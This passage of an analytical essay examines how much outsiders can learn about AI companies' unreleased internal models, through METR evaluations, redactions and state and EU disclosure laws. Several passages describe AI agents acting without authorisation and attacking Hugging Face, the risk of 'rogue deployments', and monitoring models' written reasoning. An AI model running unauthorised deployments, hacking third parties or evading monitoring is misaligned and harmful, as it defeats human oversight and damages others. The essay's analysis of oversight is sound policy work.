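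An incident can also reveal a research model only if the incident itself comes to light. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents behaving in unauthorised ways in late May. A security alert in June led responders to the same set of tests, but they let the tests continue. OpenAI looked further only after another alert in July, and could match its findings to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already announced. OpenAI's admission then led Anthropic to search its records. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been a little worse, outsiders might not have learned about either company's research model. Legal duties to report incidents could make disclosure depend less on luck, but a research model that caused no trouble would still go unreported.

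## What evaluators found inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company can examine undisclosed work without waiting for an experiment to go wrong. METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, also carried out two broader studies in 2026. In February and March it tested the best internal models of four companies, and from August to October it examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. These studies are the closest outsiders have come to a general view of undisclosed work. METR reached its own conclusions both times, but the companies could remove confidential information. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they let it use their models for free.

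### Four companies' internal models

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

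METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the tests behind this conclusion, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program or looking for security flaws, and completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do.

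METR also learned that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. A model that could do so would be a different kind of system from the ones on sale, and much harder to monitor. So if any of the companies was experimenting with such a design in March 2026, the design had not yet produced that company's most capable model.

At the time, METR's main measure, the time horizon, was too coarse to detect a release gap of a few months. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading public model that spring. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the test's tasks. Time horizons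 had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers nearly two years of progress. A model three months ahead would have a time horizon only about 1.4 times as long, a difference the test could not reliably detect.

The terms of the pilot also limited what METR could tell the public. Each company could leave at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have mentioned that company. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements.

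METR acknowledged that because it depends on good relationships with the companies, it did not object to every redaction and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes its findings less useful for explaining why they release what they do. If one company's internal model had been far ahead of the other three, METR would have had reason not to draw attention to it.

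### An index of Anthropic's progress

METR's second study looked at one company, Anthropic, in more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

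*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this time METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It had the models' test scores and the dates they became available to most employees. The dates let it put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the company's products.

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, explains that Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds its own internal benchmarks. The method combines many benchmarks into one score per model, even if no model has taken all of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* identifies the technique as item response theory, which exam designers also use. It treats every result as the outcome of two unknowns, the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty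 D. In the simplest version, a model's expected score p is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(C − D)), which means that C − D = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If an older model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, its ability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and is about 2 units below the hard one's. A newer model that is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50% must then be about 2 units more able than the older model. The full method fits all the abilities and difficulties together and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

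The formula also makes the index less reliable as models improve. An increase from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of ability, but an increase from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A few mislabelled questions can therefore shift a top model's score considerably, and METR noted that models were nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also varies. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used at earlier launches.

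### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and divided the later rate by the earlier one. The ratio depends on the choice of models and assumptions.

| Calculation | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier fit, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
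| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's staff were not unanimous about the overall judgement, which they based partly on other evidence the public can't see.

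METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, in which case the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.9 figure would still hold.

Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio. But across the industry, Epoch AI had found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so Anthropic sped up from a rate that was already fast by earlier standards.

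The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is more informative about hidden models than its size suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could explain the data by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. Six months after a change, a single jump of 5 points and a doubling of the rate would both put the best model 10 points above where it was at the time of the change. After a year, the jump would give 15 points and the doubled rate 20. Only scores from the most recent models can distinguish the two explanations, and Anthropic had not released some of those models. The unreleased models' scores made a lasting change of pace more plausible, so outsiders were missing evidence about the direction of the whole field as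 well as the use of a few models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called that figure substantially uncertain, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now tried far more of their ideas.

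In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this very little weight. It had reason to be careful, because in a trial using data from early 2025, METR (2026) had found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower. A larger trial that began in August 2025 gave unreliable results, because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. In May 2026 METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research.

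Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that we should nonetheless expect a figure near 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra notes that models improve through better methods as well as more training computation. If each used to contribute half of the improvement and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, the factor is 2.5.

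Researchers also need computation for their experiments. Cotra assumes computation matters as much as the researchers' own work, so progress in methods grows with the square root of how fast they work. To improve methods two to three times as fast with the same computation, they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

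The match with the Slack polls is suggestive, but how close it is depends on the assumption used. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity. Under that assumption, the calculation applied to Mythos Preview above implies that a 12-fold gain would multiply the rate by only 1.6. This is still within METR's range, so the polls and the index are compatible under both assumptions, but they don't confirm that the pace has doubled.

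### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where missing evidence had affected them. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

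Bot Mutiny lists the subjects that METR had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.

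The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic believes it knows things its rivals don't. They concern methods of improving models and the rate at which those methods produce gains, so they suggest secret knowledge more than a finished product that hasn't been released. Anthropic could be mistaken, because companies are often wrong about what their competitors have worked out. Still, Anthropic has kept improving its models quickly, which suggests that at least some of what it withheld would be useful to others.

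Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This reasoning fits both the commercial and the precaution explanations, as Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI research did, because secrecy both protects a lead and avoids speeding up everyone else.

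A company's motive for withholding information is easier to test when the information would not help a competitor build better models. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Knowing the split would be of little help in training a model, though it could reveal something about the company's plans. The check would also have shown whether the company's use of computing power matched its public concern about safety. Dropping it is hard to justify as a way to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but Anthropic could have had practical reasons.

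Some of this secrecy has since weakened. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen since GPT-3.5, and proposed using such measurements to agree on limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve and wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". The curves let outsiders compare how much the companies' base models have improved, but they don't show how the companies did it or what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish a measure of its progress once a rival had done so.

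### The public and private versions of one report

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

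The number two mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, a company following the policy must judge whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

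The public version was not false, and "just below two" is close to "roughly two." Still, the more modest wording Anthropic chose in August is unexpected from a company that supposedly exaggerates its models' power for publicity. Anthropic had an incentive to impress investors with rapid progress, but it also had an incentive to stay below the threshold in its own policy.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

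OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI, but it made the measurements itself. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

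In a second post under the same main title, on 18 November, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for difficult work on inference code, the software that runs finished models.

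An agent that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can still be comparable to an intern who can do several days' work, because the intern has a supervisor. If a project consists of three such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent working alone will finish about 10% of the time. A researcher who checks each step and restarts the failures can finish many more projects. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers hand over. They may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement, or keep back tasks they expect the agents to fail.

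OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments its researchers run. People still decided which ideas to pursue. METR described a similar situation at Anthropic, where AI mainly helped people and could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

Insiders also appear to use far more AI than the public. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached about $23,000. A customer with a $20-a-month subscription pays about 67 cents a day, so the ratio is about 3,600 to one for the median researcher and 34,500 to one for the heaviest users. This comparison is crude, and the true ratios are lower because subscribers can often use more than their fee would buy at list prices. The forecaster Peter Wildeford,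 whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the companies' advantage in computation at something like 10,000 to one.

### How far ahead insiders are

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, has tried to estimate the insiders' advantage in months. *How useful is the information you get* compares a job at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know some months from now. He guesses that, for somebody who wants to make AI safer, the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. The company employees he asked gave similar answers.

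The estimate predates METR's study of Anthropic. It also applies only to a well-connected researcher who constantly hears rumours and talks to company staff, so most people are further behind. It measures how useful the information is, not how much better the models are. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable secrets concern how companies train models to behave and how their managers react to warning signs. He considers new designs and algorithms the least important category, partly because models with published weights are not far behind those without.

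Insiders have sometimes known about advances before the public did. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance model size against the amount of training text before DeepMind published its findings, and OpenAI had a long lead in training models to reason. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors also knew about this training. But insiders learn mostly about their own employer, so an engineer at Anthropic has to wait for news of OpenAI's best model like everyone else outside OpenAI.

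METR's findings give some reason to doubt the figure of 2.5 months. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They are among the best-informed outsiders, and Anthropic's internal data changed their minds. But secrecy only partly explains their surprise, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

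At 1.9 times the old rate, 2.5 months of progress would previously have taken almost five months, and the progress made during a four-month delay between a result and its release would have taken nearly eight. Shlegeris expected competition to keep shortening the delay unless one company pulled clearly ahead, in which case it could release less.

### Different abilities, or the same ones earlier

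Most of this evidence suggests that the companies' internal models have the same abilities that public models will have some months later. The internal models in METR's pilot had familiar strengths and weaknesses, and they reasoned in writing as the public models do. Anthropic's unreleased models continued the trend set by its products, but improved at a faster rate. At OpenAI, the agents did well at work that is easy to check and badly at some ordinary engineering. If a company had secretly solved a basic problem such as continual learning, its results should have been less uneven, and its researchers would have had less need to direct every project.

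However, an index can't settle the question, because it places all models on one scale. A model that learned from months of work, or that judged research ideas unusually well, might get an ordinary score on benchmarks made of short, separate tasks. METR's acceleration estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and its staff did not try the newest models. In the pilot, METR asked for each company's most capable models, which would have excluded a strange but promising experiment that was still worse than the main model at most things.

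Autonomous AI research is where a company's internal system is most likely to differ from its public models in kind, rather than only in degree. Anthropic's researchers described to METR "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon contribute to the central parts of training without human guidance. If that happened, the internal system would do something no customer could buy, even if it had the same design as the public models and was only a few months newer. METR did not think this had happened by October 2026.

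## What the law makes companies reveal

METR could study internal models only because the companies agreed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A law can require disclosure without a company's consent. Three American states and the European Union now have rules that apply to models a company uses only internally. Legislators wrote these rules to prevent disasters, so they cover a model's dangers but not the company's reasons for not selling it.

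### A research model that fifty people use

Suppose a company trains a model clearly stronger than anything it sells. Fifty employees use it for research, and the company never offers it to customers.

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. Their laws apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The operation count includes training any earlier model that the new one builds on, so a modest variant of a large product can qualify. But a company could test a new way of learning in a small model without having to report anything about it, because the model would fall below the threshold. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the size of Google's largest HOPE model, would have to train on about 13 quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, assuming six operations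 per parameter per token.

If the fifty-person model is above the threshold, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to it. The law, in force since January 2026, requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so the company wouldn't have to publish one here. Lending the model to an outside evaluator such as METR wouldn't count as deployment either.

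The company would still have to publish a general framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

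This summary might include one sentence, or nothing, about a model that is merely better than the company's product. The law doesn't require companies to list their internal models, give test scores or compare them with their products. It also gives companies considerable freedom to decide, in their own frameworks, when to make an assessment.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summaries, but developers need the state's agreement to submit them on any schedule other than a quarterly one. Developers must also register their names, offices, owners and contacts with the Department of Financial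 Services, but not their models. The department can require further information in the registration form, so it might be able to ask for a list of models. But the law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that a company built and used entirely in San Francisco.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in any state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, although the company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's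 report, and regulators also get a redacted version.

An auditor checking the company's assessments of internal use would probably learn that the fifty-person model existed, but the public probably wouldn't. The auditor reports on whether the company followed the law and has no duty to describe individual models.

European law is harder to apply. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the Act covers systems a company puts into service in the EU for its "own use". Under a passage in the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Connecting the fifty-person model to the company's code and tools would probably meet that condition.

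Yet Kwon and Casper also conclude that regulators would mainly see a high-level safety framework for an internal-only model, because signatories owe a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the preamble makes the internal model count as on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. They describe the key boundaries as untested.

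The detailed report would be useful. It has to describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But it would go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, although the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Because the framework's timetable depends on a release date, it would not cover a model that the company never plans to release. Outsiders know little else about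 the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on it.

| Rule | In effect from | What the company would owe for the fifty-person model | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Department of Financial Services, and other agencies it decides to inform |
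| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus access for an auditor | State emergency agency and the auditor; the public gets a redacted audit report |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began | A general safety framework, and possibly a detailed report on the model | EU AI Office |
| US voluntary framework | Called for in June 2026 | Probably nothing | Nobody |

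### Where research becomes use

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in rules like these. The most important for the fifty-person model is the unclear line between research and use. A company that uses a model to help build the next one is doing research, but it is also relying on the model for real work. If regulators define research too narrowly, they burden harmless experiments, but if they define it too broadly, a company can call almost anything research.

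In the EU, the exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it applies to models that researchers build to study safety, but not to ones that speed up commercial development. The fifty employees might begin by studying the model's behaviour and later have it write training code for the next product. That would end the exemption, perhaps without anyone noticing.

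The state laws have no general research exemption, but they have a similar problem. A company's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally", and none of the three laws defines "extensively". The number of users is a poor measure of how much a company depends on a model, because a small group can use a lot of AI. At the median use that OpenAI reported for its researchers in October, $2,400 a day each at list prices, fifty people would use $120,000 worth of AI a day. At the rate of its heaviest users, they would use $1.15 million worth.

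This ambiguity matters less for the quarterly summaries, because the duty to provide them applies to "internal use", without the word "extensively". Even if only fifty people used the model, the company would have to report on any assessment it had made of the model's catastrophic risk, though it might not have made one.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would have trouble checking this from outside the company. A limit on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

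The second gap is that internal models change continuously, while the rules assume distinct versions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. The system may also have split into several variants, as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack had.

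The third gap is that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A product generates complaints, reviews and outside research, but an internal model may leave no such trace. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers submit trial plans before testing. Their analysis predates the Illinois law, whose audits should partly close this gap starting in 2028.

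### Incidents and employees

All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The limit drops to 24 hours in all three if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

These deadlines apply only to incidents, which the states define narrowly. An incident must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the OpenAI incident fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

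OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards." OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger. It also had less to lose from a stricter law by then, because it had already disclosed its own incident and the law would bind its competitors too.

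Even a broader definition would not have made Anthropic report its earliest incidents in April, when they happened. Reporting periods start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, and Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched its records in July. The state laws don't set a schedule for such searches.

Employees could reveal what the reports leave out, but the special protection for whistleblowers is also narrow. In California and Illinois, it covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher among the fifty might not qualify if they only trained the model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility in California. Employees there who don't qualify can still report violations under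 the state's general whistleblower law. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency agency. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. Knowing that managers had shelved a better, safe model to protect an existing product would not meet either condition. These provisions also don't protect disclosures to journalists.

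### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that companies should answer about their internal models. They would count a model as internal even if customers can also use it, as long as staff use it for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. Most of the questions concern safeguards and oversight, but several bear on whether companies have better models than the ones they sell.

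One question is how an internal model relates to the company's products. If the company distilled a product from a larger internal model, cost is a likely reason it didn't release the larger one. If the internal model has a different design, outsiders would want to know why the company built it and what happened to it.

Charnock and colleagues also want scores on a few public benchmarks. They suggest RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long software tasks. Regular scores would let outsiders measure the release gap directly instead of inferring it from demonstrations. Outsiders would learn less about an unusual experiment that did badly on standard tests, and the best models may soon reach the maximum score on both benchmarks.

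The third item is the share of a company's internal inference that runs on these models, averaged over a month. This would help to distinguish a rarely used model from one the company depends on. But the figure is ambiguous because the definition covers both released and unreleased models. Suppose a company runs 60% of its internal inference on a model that customers can buy and 10% on unreleased models, and all of these models do sensitive work. The company would report 70%. It would need to report the two shares separately to show how much it relies on unreleased models.

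Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they prioritise four items. One is a broad question about how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models. The others concern monitoring, safeguards and human review of changes to the training process. The four leave out benchmark scores and the share of computing, so a company could answer them all and still leave the size of the release gap vague.

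### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to resist publishing some of this. News that an internal model belongs to a new family could reveal a training run to competitors long before the product appears. A description of how staff use the model could expose the company's working methods. If one company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, others might hurry to do the same. Details of safeguards could help thieves or a model evade them. Charnock and colleagues add that a company that expects to publish its findings may investigate itself less thoroughly.

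They propose giving the public a high-level report, redacted where necessary, and giving regulators or auditors the details in confidence. Companies could reveal a model's family to regulators first and to the public after a short delay, and give computing figures as rough summaries. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

Confidential filing meets the objection about rivals fairly well, since competitors would learn little unless a file leaked. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already have such arrangements. But someone still has to check the files. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a record that regulators can use against them later. That seems optimistic where regulators can't inspect the models. California's maximum fine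 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the quarterly summaries.

People outside government also learn little from confidential reports. A regulator might find out that the fifty-person model exists, conclude that it poses no catastrophic risk, and have no reason to tell anyone.

### What has appeared so far

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force by early December 2026. Its visible results are the frameworks and transparency reports on companies' websites. The law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. The legislature noted when it passed SB 53 that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a company can use an ordinary system card as its transparency report.

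The summaries of internal use are new, but the public can't see them or find out how many companies have filed them. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state must publish annual figures on safety incidents and employees' reports, with names removed, but it doesn't have to do the same for the internal-use summaries. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Both can include other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they might eventually include general information about internal use.

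GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out SB 53, says the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law. Its text supports them, at least for internal models. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no explicit power to inspect a model or demand the assessment behind a summary.

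California legislators have proposed going further. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a plan to station independent auditors inside the companies, where they could come across experiments without waiting for a summary. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that companies use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research, much as Anthropic has started to do voluntarily. To enforce the delay, the state would need to know when a company finished a model and when its researchers began using it, even if the company never meant to sell it.

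## How an outsider can tell the explanations apart

The disclosure laws cover a model's dangers, so a company can obey them without explaining why it withheld a model. Outsiders have to infer the reason from what the company sells, publishes and spends.

### The cases side by side

The newest case is from 4 December, when Kaplan published measurements of Anthropic's models. The charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

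Other internal models have been barely different from public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares two internal versions on METR's chart of Anthropic's progress with public models from the same dates. The gaps were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. So an outsider who learns that an unreleased model exists knows little about how much better it is.

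The table lists the main cases. Some rows may overlap, since Anthropic's research Claude could be one of the three models on its charts.

| What was withheld | For how long | Stated reason | How it became known | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, for developers | Since July 2025 | Chips needed for future models | OpenAI's announcement | Commercial, though high cost was also a technical limit |
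| Claude 3.5 Opus | Never released | None | A missed release date and a press report | Unclear |
| o3-preview | 3.8 months, until a different o3 went on sale | Sold version tuned for chat and products | OpenAI's demonstration | Capability limit, mainly on cost |
| Automatic reasoning for free ChatGPT users | Since December 2025 | More choice for users | OpenAI's release notes | Commercial |
| Less flattering versions of GPT-4o | A few days in April 2025 | Users liked the flattering one | Users' complaints, then a newspaper investigation | Commercial |
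| Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick | Never released | None | Meta's own ranking claim | Commercial, as advertising |
| Continual learning | Still missing | None | Its absence from products | Capability limit |
| Q* | 9.7 months, if it became o1-preview | None | A leak | Capability limit, since the work was probably unfinished |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | 4.3 months, until DeepSeek published a similar one | None | OpenAI's announcement | Unclear |
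| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 2.3 months, or not yet over | Time needed to release it responsibly | OpenAI's announcement | Capability limit or precaution |
| Anthropic's research Claude | Not released by 24 November 2026 | None | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, until the filtered Fable 5 | Danger of hacking | A data leak, then Anthropic's announcement | Precaution |
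| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days in June 2026 | A security concern that the government did not explain | Anthropic's statement | Precaution, by the government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped | Poor results in alignment tests | A press report | Precaution and capability limit |
| The prototype that attacked Hugging Face | Never meant for release | It was for research | The attack | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three internal models | Not released by 4 December 2026 | A general pause on releases, announced on 30 November | Anthropic's charts | Unclear |
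| Most of METR's best evidence on Anthropic | Since November 2026 | It could help rivals speed up | METR's report | Commercial or precaution |

No company in the table admitted to withholding a model to protect its lead, though Anthropic gave roughly that reason for withholding information. A company has little to gain from such an admission, so the lack of one is weak evidence that no company had this motive. Companies explain their decisions most fully when the reason makes them look good, as concern about hacking does. Outsiders therefore need tests that don't depend on the company's account.

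### Paying for more effort

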